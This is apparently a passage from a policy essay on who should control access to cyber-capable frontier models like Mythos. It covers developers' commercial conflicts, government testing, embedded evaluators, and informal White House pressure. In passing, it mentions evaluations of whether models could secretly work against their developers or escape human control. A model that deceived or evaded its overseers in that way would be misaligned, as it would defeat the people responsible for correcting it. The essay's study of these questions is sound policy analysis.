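A developer may also want to keep rivals out. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model, and OpenAI's terms barred using its models' output to develop competing models. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, though Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing. These clauses protect a developer from copying, but they are harder to defend in cybersecurity. Anthropic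 sells its own product there, Claude Security, and an applicant that makes security software may be both a useful defender and a competitor.

The need for revenue encourages lax vetting. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so every active customer helps cover them. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors that its customer checks vary by access channel, which could limit its ability to keep out malicious users. If a channel that brings in a lot of money has weaker checks, tightening them will be expensive.

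Other commercial interests encourage strict vetting. When computing capacity is scarce, a developer can save it by limiting who uses an expensive model. In June 2025 Anthropic cut back its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a maker of programming tools that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TechCrunch that it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also cited limited computing capacity. An outsider can't tell how much each reason counted. That case involved ordinary models, and it doesn't show that Anthropic restricted Mythos to save capacity. The company's offer of up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing participants suggests otherwise.

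Restricting a model can also be good advertising, because it suggests to investors and customers that the model is powerful. ITPro's *Anthropic is worried hackers could abuse its Claude Mythos AI model* said Glasswing could be a defining moment for Anthropic as it approached a possible IPO, and that it was unusual for a technology company to announce a gated release. The publicity would have been valuable whether or not Anthropic wanted it.

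A hypothetical example shows how a developer can be too lax and too strict at the same time. A consultancy and a small water company apply for access, and each would make repairs worth $300,000 to itself and others. An attack would cost $50 million in total, of which the developer would bear $1 million in lawsuits and lost business. Vetting costs $3,000 per applicant. The example leaves out the cost of running the model.

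| | Consultancy | Water company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment to the developer | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| Chance that access leads to an attack | 1% | 0.1% |
| Developer's expected gain from approval | $187,000 | −$2,000 |
| Everyone's expected gain from approval | −$203,000 | $247,000 |
| Developer's most profitable choice | Approve | Refuse |
| Best choice for everyone | Refuse | Approve |

The developer misjudges both applicants because it receives the payment but bears only 2% of the harm and gets none of the benefit from the repairs. Larger fines would make it more careful about the consultancy, but they would also make the water company even less attractive. Subsidies like the credits Anthropic and OpenAI have offered could correct the mistake about the water company, but not the one about the consultancy.

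### Glasswing's partners

Anthropic listed eleven outside launch partners for Glasswing. Most were large technology companies, though they also included the bank JPMorganChase. At least five of the eleven, or their parent companies, invest in Anthropic or supply it with computing power or chips.

| Partner | Investment in Anthropic | Computing power or chips | Resale of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
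| Amazon | Shareholder | At least $110 billion over ten years | Yes |
| Google | Shareholder | Up to $114.5 billion through 2033 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Announced up to $5 billion in November 2025 | $44.9 billion | Yes |
| Nvidia | Announced up to $10 billion in November 2025 | Chips, largely through cloud companies | None reported |
| Broadcom | None reported | Computing infrastructure | None reported |

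The spending figures come from the prospectus, so they describe Anthropic's commitments six months after it announced Glasswing. But its ties with Amazon and Google were already years old when it made that announcement. Anthropic reached the $110 billion agreement with Amazon in April 2026, the month Glasswing began, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The Hacker News reported that partners could use Mythos directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and that after the free credits it cost $25 per million input tokens (the units of text a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were partners themselves, could therefore earn money when other partners used the model.

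The overlap has an innocent explanation. The few companies that can supply an AI developer with computing power on this scale are also the ones whose flaws would endanger the most people. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest clouds, and Nvidia's chips are in most AI data centers. A neutral official asked to protect as many people as possible would probably choose the same companies.

Anthropic included Google and Microsoft in Glasswing, though both compete with it. This is only weak evidence that it didn't use Glasswing to shut out rivals, because it relied on both companies for computing power and could hardly have excluded them. Whether it gave access to OpenAI and Meta would be a better test. Neither was a launch partner, but they may have been among the 40 or so other organizations that got access, since Anthropic didn't name them all.

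To learn more about the motive, an investigator would compare equally important and equally secure organizations with and without commercial ties to Anthropic. She would need the names of the organizations Anthropic considered and rejected, and a full list of its commercial ties. Even the list of ties is hard to assemble. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with the filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found that both sides named only four of eighteen ties. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, had disclosed that Anthropic committed about $11.6 billion to it, but the prospectus didn't name Akamai. If Akamai applied for restricted access, someone relying on the prospectus wouldn't know it was an important supplier.

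### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic tells investors that its trusted access programs are one of its protections against misuse. It also admits that it makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that it will identify the right capabilities to restrict. Wrongly refusing an applicant also loses the company a paying customer, but the warnings that reporters picked out of its prospectus mainly concern wrongly allowing access.

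Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that lack similar constraints. Yeni Şafak reported that more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If that pattern holds, a developer that keeps a new model from most customers for six months misses most of the period when that model would earn money.

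These statements are weak evidence of how Anthropic treats applicants. Companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, partly because a disclosed risk is harder to sue over. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks the company used the filing to play down how much it would pay for safety. A company wanting to reassure investors would have reason to do that even if it were willing to pay a great deal.

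### Losses the companies have accepted

The companies' best reply is that they have acted against their financial interests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to follow its mission. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, though many customers would presumably have paid for it. OpenAI held back a new model in September after poor results in safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Monitoring vetted users may also cost companies money. According to thezvi, data-retention issues with the Fable model were among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter.

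The size of these losses is hard to establish. In the second quarter of 2026, while Mythos remained closed to the public, Anthropic's revenue rose 145% from the previous quarter, to the $11.56 billion reported in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. The company might have earned more by releasing the model, but it might also have lost customers if someone had used Mythos in a major attack.

Restraint can benefit a company in other ways. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei told Fortune that year that commercial success follows from safety because businesses want models they can control and understand. In his November essay, he added that many recruits joined because of a responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. If he is right, some of the lost revenue was an investment in the company's reputation. The decisions are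 then weaker evidence that Anthropic would be as careful when caution brought no reward, though they may still have been right.

Critics also point to Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause development if its models outpaced its safety measures. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that the company dropped the pledge in February 2026. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many of the AI companies' fears are genuine but warns that the rules they ask for may also protect them from cheaper competitors.

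Even if a company proved that it had given up a lot of revenue by withholding a model from the public, this would show only that it can resist selling too widely. It might still favor its investors over equally qualified applicants with no ties to it when choosing the few who get access.

### Safeguards inside the company

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public benefit, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term good. This protects directors who turn down a profitable but dangerous customer, and Anthropic has warned investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for that reason, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some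 investors might value the shares less because of it.

But "balance" is a weaker requirement than Thompson's, which puts the primary interest first. A benefit corporation's directors may give profit considerable weight. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty. A water company that Anthropic turned away couldn't sue on that basis, but a major investor that Anthropic favored might be able to.

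The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stronger check. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and it elects and can remove a majority of the board. If Anthropic repeatedly favored its suppliers, the trustees could replace the directors who allowed it. But they can't dismiss the chief executive directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that they also have no authority over daily management or strategy. They therefore don't decide which applicants get access.

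After the IPO, a single special share will give Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder holds more than 240 million ordinary shares. The founders would therefore gain a great deal from a higher share price. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so they can't vote for directors who would favor them, but Anthropic still needs their computers.

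Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, which could ask management for figures on who gets access. One of its two members, Vas Narasimhan, runs the drug company Novartis, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If Novartis applied for restricted biology capabilities, he would have a conflict of interest and would normally take no part in that decision.

One safeguard would be to separate the staff who vet applicants from the staff who sell to them. Investment banks had to do something similar after regulators accused their analysts of praising companies to win business for their colleagues. In a 2003 settlement, ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and to stop linking analysts' pay to investment-banking revenue. AI companies need a similar separation because some organizations apply through the people who sell to them, such as a Google Cloud account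 team. OpenAI says that a purchase doesn't guarantee approval, and that promise is more credible if neither the reviewers nor the person they report to has sales targets. This separation would protect reviewers from pressure from salespeople, but not from a chief executive who wants to keep a supplier happy.

Disclosure is cheaper than any of these measures and probably weaker. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* describes research showing that advisers who disclose a conflict may feel free to give more biased advice because they have warned their clients. Clients who know about an adviser's interest can also feel pressure to satisfy it. If Anthropic disclosed commercial ties to certain cloud companies, an applicant might move its business to one of them in the hope of better treatment.

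### Outside review of decisions

An outside reviewer with access to the applicant's file and no share in the company's revenue could reconsider individual decisions. Of these safeguards, only this one could directly correct a single wrongful refusal. But if reviews depended on complaints, they would miss nearly every wrongful approval, because an attacker who gets access has no reason to complain. Reviewers would also need to check a random sample of approvals.

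A large enough sample of decisions could reveal bias that no single file would show. Suppose the company approved 90 of 100 applicants with commercial ties to it and 60 of 100 without. Reviewers then decide all 200 cases again without seeing information about those ties. If they also approve 90 and 60, the first group probably had stronger applications. If they approve about 75 in each group, the ties probably explain the original difference. The method works less well for famous applicants, such as the world's largest cloud business, because reviewers will recognize them from the rest of the file.

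As part of Amodei's plan for developing AI more carefully, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. They could also review decisions about which applicants get access to dangerous capabilities. They would need protection from the company, because a reviewer whom the developer chooses, pays and can replace also has a conflict of interest. Government officials wouldn't have that financial tie, though they may have political reasons to favor some applicants.

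## Do developers know more than governments about what to restrict and whom to trust?

The people who build and run a model understand it best, and defenders of private control can argue that they should therefore decide who may use it. A government official who reviews a company's access decisions has no share in its revenue, but she may know much less about the model. However, governments often know more about the people who might misuse it.

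### Two bodies of knowledge

A developer can test a model months before anyone else sees it, and can usually see what customers later ask it for. A government has criminal records, intelligence on foreign hacking groups, and investigators who can question an applicant's former employers.

| Question | What developers have | What governments have |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Test results, including for unreleased models and versions without safeguards | Results of their own tests, if the developer gives them access |
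| How are people using it? | Requests and answers, except from customers with zero data retention | Little, apart from investigations and companies' reports |
| Who is the applicant? | Identity documents, business records, public sanctions lists | Criminal, tax and immigration records, and intelligence files |
| Who is planning attacks? | Signs of misuse on their own models | Intelligence on foreign states and criminal groups |

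The government's records have limits. Any company can check the public sanctions lists, and criminal records don't cover hackers the police have never caught. Secret records can also stay wrong for years. In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form incorrectly and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a doctoral student at Stanford, on the US no-fly list. She was no threat, but she didn't win a court order requiring the government to correct its records until 2014.

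Combining what developers and governments know can help more than improving what either knows, because two weak signals can add up to a strong one. To take an invented example, suppose that 10,000 people apply for access and ten of them are malicious. The developer's checks flag six of the ten, along with 300 legitimate applicants. The government's records flag four, along with 20 legitimate applicants. About 2% of the people the developer flags are malicious, and about 17% of those the government flags. If the two make their errors independently, they will both flag three people on average, and 80% of those will be malicious. However, a foreign agent with a well-prepared false identity might get past both.

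Governments can't simply give companies their intelligence files, but they could check users on the companies' behalf, as the FBI does for American gun dealers. When a dealer requests a background check, the FBI tells him to proceed, wait or refuse the sale, without showing him the buyer's record. A similar system for AI developers would protect the government's secrets, but a developer would have no way to spot a case like Ibrahim's.

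### What governments can test

The main government testers are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, and the UK's AI Security Institute. Both began as AI safety institutes in 2023 and changed their names in 2025. The table gives a date for each figure, and some figures will have changed since.

| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) |
|---|---|---|
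| Money | Up to $10 million from Congress (2024) | About £66 million a year (2025) |
| Staff | Few public figures | More than 100 technical staff (2025) |
| Pay | $195,200 ceiling on most career federal salaries (2025) | Up to about £145,000 for technical posts (2025) |
| Testing | More than 40 evaluations (May 2026) | More than 30 models (December 2025) |
| Access to models | Pre-release access from five developers (May 2026) | Includes GPT-5.4-Cyber (April 2026) |

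In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $10 million in revenue about every two hours. CAISI may well have more money now than in 2024, but it would still struggle to compete for staff. In 2025, Anthropic advertised some research engineering jobs at more than $300,000 a year, not counting any shares.

CAISI's access to models has improved faster than its resources. Gold (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that the three companies had agreed in May to let CAISI evaluate their models before launch. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements earlier. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, the developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards, and the new agreements allow testing in classified settings. The weaker safeguards matter because testers learn little from a refusal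 about what the model could do if an attacker bypassed its restrictions.

Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told CNN that CAISI had fewer people and less computing power for rigorous testing than the big technology companies. She thought the partnerships could help by providing more resources. Those resources would improve CAISI's testing but also make it more dependent on the companies it tests.

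Other agencies have had less reliable access. CISA, which helps defend US civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, got full access to Mythos Preview only around June 10, 2026, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). For about nine weeks after Project Glasswing began, some private companies had fuller access to the model than CISA, which is responsible for warning the country about software flaws. CISA still lacked clear guidance from the White House, so Anthropic may not have been the only obstacle. Later that month, parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect classified networks, lost access to the newer Mythos 5 amid a supply-chain dispute involving Anthropic, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

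By August the NSA was asking developers for "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). The agency was helping to run the voluntary testing program that the June executive order created. Its deputy director did not confirm whether any developer had given it an unreleased model. With that access, the NSA could test a model and compare the results with what it knows about foreign hackers, which few other institutions could do.

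The White House excluded open-weight models from the program. The NSA can download these models itself once they are public, so it loses only the early warning, but early warning matters most for models that nobody can withdraw after release.

### Disclosure, testing and audits

Governments can learn more about models without matching the companies' salaries. The simplest way is to require disclosure, as California's SB 53 already does. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would add requirements for testing, audits and embedded evaluators.

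A disclosure duty is cheap to run, but it mostly produces documents written by the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication can't be enough on its own, because many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. For example, a full account of how OpenAI's filters catch malicious requests would help people evade them.

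Testing models before release gives officials their own evidence. They can run the same tests on several developers' models, which a developer can't easily do with its rivals' unreleased work. But test results apply to the model as it was when tested, and the developer may change the model or its safeguards a month later. Testing before release also can't show what customers will do with the model.

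An audit can examine the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, their near-term goal for leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole organization. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet. The proposed audits cover misuse by customers, so an auditor could in principle check whether a company follows its own criteria for granting access.

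Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organizations that assess AI developers and would get more work if governments took up the proposal. The paper does suggest ways to control auditors, including disclosure of their financial ties, waiting periods before they move to or from the industry, and a nonprofit body that could withdraw their accreditation.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, doubts that there is yet much to audit. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. She concludes that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on private judgment. Hacking ability is easier to measure, because an exploit either works on a test system or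 doesn't. So officials can probably catch up with developers on which cyber capabilities to restrict before they catch up on how to keep a model under control.

### What embedded evaluators have produced

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison somewhat overstates the evaluators' independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms, while a bank can't choose its supervisors or limit what they examine.

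Those negotiations were difficult, with both companies seeking significant control over what the evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and about as much access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

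Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. This review is more relevant to which capabilities to restrict than METR's work is, but SecureBio has less freedom to report what it finds because it needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

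METR published two reports on Anthropic on November 5. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the work began well before the embedded-evaluator commitment and was separate from it. The reports therefore can't count as results of the commitment, but they are the best available evidence of what close access can reveal.

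METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's own index of test results, METR found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, compared with the 1.7 Anthropic had previously published. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's explanation that its figure was higher because it included unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi treats those models as decisive evidence of acceleration. With public models alone, he writes, someone could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. An official who saw only public models could therefore expect the next dangerous capability later than the developer did.

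METR's second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it disagreed with the company on one point, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Without private data, an outsider would have had little basis for disputing the company's view.

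Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the main report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason, that the evidence could help other developers move faster, is a serious one. But a government deciding what to restrict would need the full evidence, perhaps under a duty to keep it secret.

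OpenAI followed on November 16 by reaching agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will place six people at the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns by trial and error), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026). The four organizations have yet to publish their reports.

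thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of employee-level access, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. Apollo, for example, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

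None of this work has yet covered who gets access to dangerous capabilities. METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, and OpenAI's first assessments cover models in training and in use inside the company. An evaluator who can't see customer data can't tell whether a refused hospital deserved approval, or whether an approved consultancy is attacking someone. For evaluators to review such decisions, the companies would have to show them applicants' files and some usage records, with safeguards for customers' secrets.

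### Estlund's objection

Even if developers knew more than governments about everything relevant, David Estlund's objection to Raz would still apply. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund argued that expertise alone doesn't give someone authority over others, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that a stranger should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle her to confiscate his cigarettes.

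Estlund accepted that some people know more than others about political questions. But he thought power over other people needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. A well-educated group may also have biases that cancel out its advantages, even if nobody has identified those biases. Anthropic's security staff, for example, may judge exploits very well and still underestimate the needs of rural hospitals because few of the staff have worked in one.

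The main reply is that an authority unable to judge a risk fails the people it should protect. The philosopher Jason Brennan has argued that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent high-stakes decisions. Jurors who ignore the evidence wrong the defendant, even if the court selected them properly. A licensing office that couldn't tell an exploit attackers could use from a harmless demonstration would likewise wrong the hospital patients who depend on it, even if it had a mandate from the legislature.

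Brennan's principle can disqualify an incompetent agency from deciding, but it doesn't give the developer the right to decide instead. Similarly, a judge who dismisses careless jurors doesn't let the best-informed spectator decide the verdict. Estlund wanted decisions to be competent as well as fair. He pointed out that tossing a coin is fair, and held that democratic decisions have authority partly because democracy tends to do better than chance. So the two philosophers could agree that an incompetent agency shouldn't decide, and that a company needs more than competence to have the right to decide.

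Raz could accept greater competence as a basis for the developer's authority, but the developer's advantage shrinks as officials gain access to models and learn to test them. If the developer keeps its advantage by refusing to share test results, it is causing the ignorance it cites as a reason to let it decide.

Judges and juries have long decided cases on subjects they don't understand, after hearing from experts such as engineers and doctors. This works badly when every available expert works for one side. A government that learned about Mythos only from Anthropic would have the same problem, so independent evaluators matter even when they know less than the company's staff.

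### Which decisions to leave to developers

Developers' knowledge counts most in deciding what to restrict. If Anthropic's engineers discover during training that a model can write working exploits, nobody else may know for weeks, and the company has to be free to withhold the model that day. But this only justifies letting the company make the first decision. A test might show that a model breaks into a protected network in three out of ten attempts, but whether that is too dangerous for public release depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. Once officials have seen the same results, the developer's knowledge gives it no special claim to decide that.

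The case for letting developers decide who qualifies is weaker, because they have only part of the relevant information. They are well placed to judge whether a customer's accounts are secure and to notice when an approved tester's requests start to look like an attack, but not to discover that an applicant's company is a front for a foreign intelligence service. Most applicants, such as a researcher with a public record of reporting flaws, probably don't appear in any intelligence file, so government records would add little. This division of knowledge supports letting developers handle routine applications and monitoring, with the government also checking applicants for the most dangerous capabilities.

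Knowing more gives developers almost no claim to review their own decisions. A reviewer needs the applicant's file, the model's test results and sometimes a record of what the applicant did with the model. The company can show her all of these in a secure room, as it already shows METR much of its confidential research. The files won't include the company's unwritten reasons for refusing someone, but if it can't explain those to her, she has a good reason to reconsider the refusal.

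## What happens when officials informally press companies to restrict access?

Officials who learn what a model can do may want to limit who uses it before they have legal authority to do so. This happened in the United States within weeks after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026. Officials have since asked developers several times to restrict access, and developers have mostly complied.

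### The objection to wider Mythos access

In late April, Anthropic wanted to give Claude Mythos Preview to about 70 more organizations, for a total of about 120. The White House told the company it opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve that many organizations without slowing the government's own use of the model.

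The worry about misuse had some basis, because unauthorized users got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. Anthropic disputed the other reason. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* reports that a company spokesperson said computing power was "not a constraint" and that Anthropic was discussing additional participants with the government.

The concern about computing power also gave the government a conflict of interest. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already using Mythos, so officials were deciding whether other organizations should share scarce computing power that one of their own agencies wanted.

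Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific legal authority to block the expansion and no set threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have gone ahead, but it had a good deal to lose. It was already fighting the government in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, which followed a dispute about military use of its models, and the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies use those models again.

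Anthropic held back, then added about 150 organizations in June, more than twice the number officials had opposed adding. The objection seems to have only delayed the expansion. Even a short delay can leave serious flaws undiscovered for longer. The first 50 or so organizations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, or roughly 100 each per month. If 70 more had found flaws at half that rate, a month's delay would have postponed the discovery of about 3,500. The number could be much lower, since the first partners included the makers of the most widely used software.

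In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, thezvi reports that the policy analyst Neil Chilson thought this refusal did little harm but set a worrying precedent. In his view, arbitrary and informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favor companies with connections.

### An informal licensing regime

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer. Officials made a decision but, unlike in an ordinary licensing system, they published no criteria and offered no appeal.

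In June, after the Commerce Department's export-control order against Anthropic, Ball (2026) returned to the problem in *Leviathan Waking*, complaining that there was "no actual policy to criticize", only conflicting accounts from the company and the government. His newsletter, Hyperdimensional, quotes that month's executive order on AI testing, which says its testing section does not authorize mandatory licensing.

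*What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball was a senior fellow, argues that the order created a licensing system in practice. According to the essay, nobody, apparently including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a license.

Ball has since announced that he is joining OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. The job gives him a stake in how officials treat new models, though his April remark was about a restriction on one of OpenAI's competitors.

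### GPT-5.6 Sol

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers it did not name. O'Brien reported that only customers approved by the administration could use it. But OpenAI described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", according to Combs (2026), in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*. A company can share a list without asking for approval, so OpenAI's wording left it unclear who had chosen the customers.

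OpenAI said it agreed to the government's request because this seemed the best way to release GPT-5.6 Sol more widely within weeks. It wanted officials to develop "a repeatable process" for future models and did not want this arrangement to become the default. By August, ordinary users had access to the model.

OpenAI also had a recent example of what could follow a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that, according to an official who spoke to Axios, the administration had tried and failed two weeks earlier to get Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models. The Commerce Department's export-control order followed. This doesn't prove that OpenAI complied out of fear, and OpenAI also gave uncertainty about its model's abilities as a reason for a phased release.

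Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that appointees were choosing companies one by one: "No law. No process. No oversight." In The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026), John Coleman, a lawyer at the free-speech group FIRE, asked what factors officials were using.

### The trusted partner list

In July, CNBC reported that officials were dictating which organizations could use the newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the government now had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and said participation was voluntary.

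Companies wanted to join the "trusted partner" program because its members could use the most advanced models before the public. But outsiders did not know how to qualify, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. They could not consult the government's framework for reviewing new models because it was classified, as The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) reported, citing Axios.

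The government let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 in June, according to Daring Fireball's *White House Grants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Model to 100+ U.S. Institutions* (2026). Anthropic described the recipients as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Being American and protecting important systems seemed to help institutions get approved, but a regional water company still couldn't tell whether it was important enough to qualify.

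The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK government's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. A senior US official called this "our policy" for every new frontier model. Anthropic appeared to comply, since it did not give the institute Mythos 5.1. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release.

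In October, Anthropic's own program gave applicants a clearer route to Mythos 5.1. However, Anthropic still reviews its highest tier with the US government, so applicants for that tier can read what evidence Anthropic wants but not what officials look for.

### Persuasion and coercion

American courts have dealt with informal government pressure on companies, known as jawboning, mainly in cases about speech. Officials may criticize a company and try to persuade it, but they may not use threats to make it suppress speech that the government couldn't lawfully suppress itself.

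The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation, reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and sent its lists to the police. One distributor stopped selling the listed books after receiving the notices, and a police officer visited him to ask what he had done. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, because people don't lightly ignore an official's thinly veiled threat to prosecute them. The Court still allowed officials to consult distributors informally to help them obey a valid law.

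In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association (NRA) accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of pressing insurers to cut ties with it. She allegedly told executives at the Lloyd's insurance market that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA's claim go ahead. It discussed four factors, none of them decisive, that lower courts use to distinguish persuasion from coercion. The table applies them to three episodes from 2026.

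| Factor | Mythos, April | GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Emil Michael's warning, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official's words and tone | Opposition, reported secondhand | A request | A demand that companies "cooperate" |
| Power over the company | No clear power over releases, but influence as a customer | No clear power over releases, but a recent export-control order against a rival | Export controls, whose legal basis here is unsettled |
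| Whether the company perceived a threat | Unclear: Anthropic called the talks "collaborative" | Unclear: OpenAI complied but objected to a permanent process | Unclear |
| Mention of bad consequences | None reported | None reported | Renewed export controls |

According to the Cato Institute, Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, gave the warning about renewed export controls and claimed that the government had many other tools. His warning is the closest of the three to the threats in *Bantam Books*. But he was speaking about companies in general, and a court would want to know whether it had caused a particular restriction.

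The April and June requests are harder to classify. A polite request can be coercive if the person making it has just punished someone else for refusing, so there is a stronger case for calling the June request coercive than the April one.

### Who can sue

The company under pressure has the clearest right to sue, but it may have little reason to. In *Bantam Books*, the Supreme Court recognized that a distributor may not lose enough money from a few titles to go to court. It let the publishers sue because they had more at stake. OpenAI had a similar choice in June between accepting a few weeks of limited sales and filing a lawsuit that could have lasted years.

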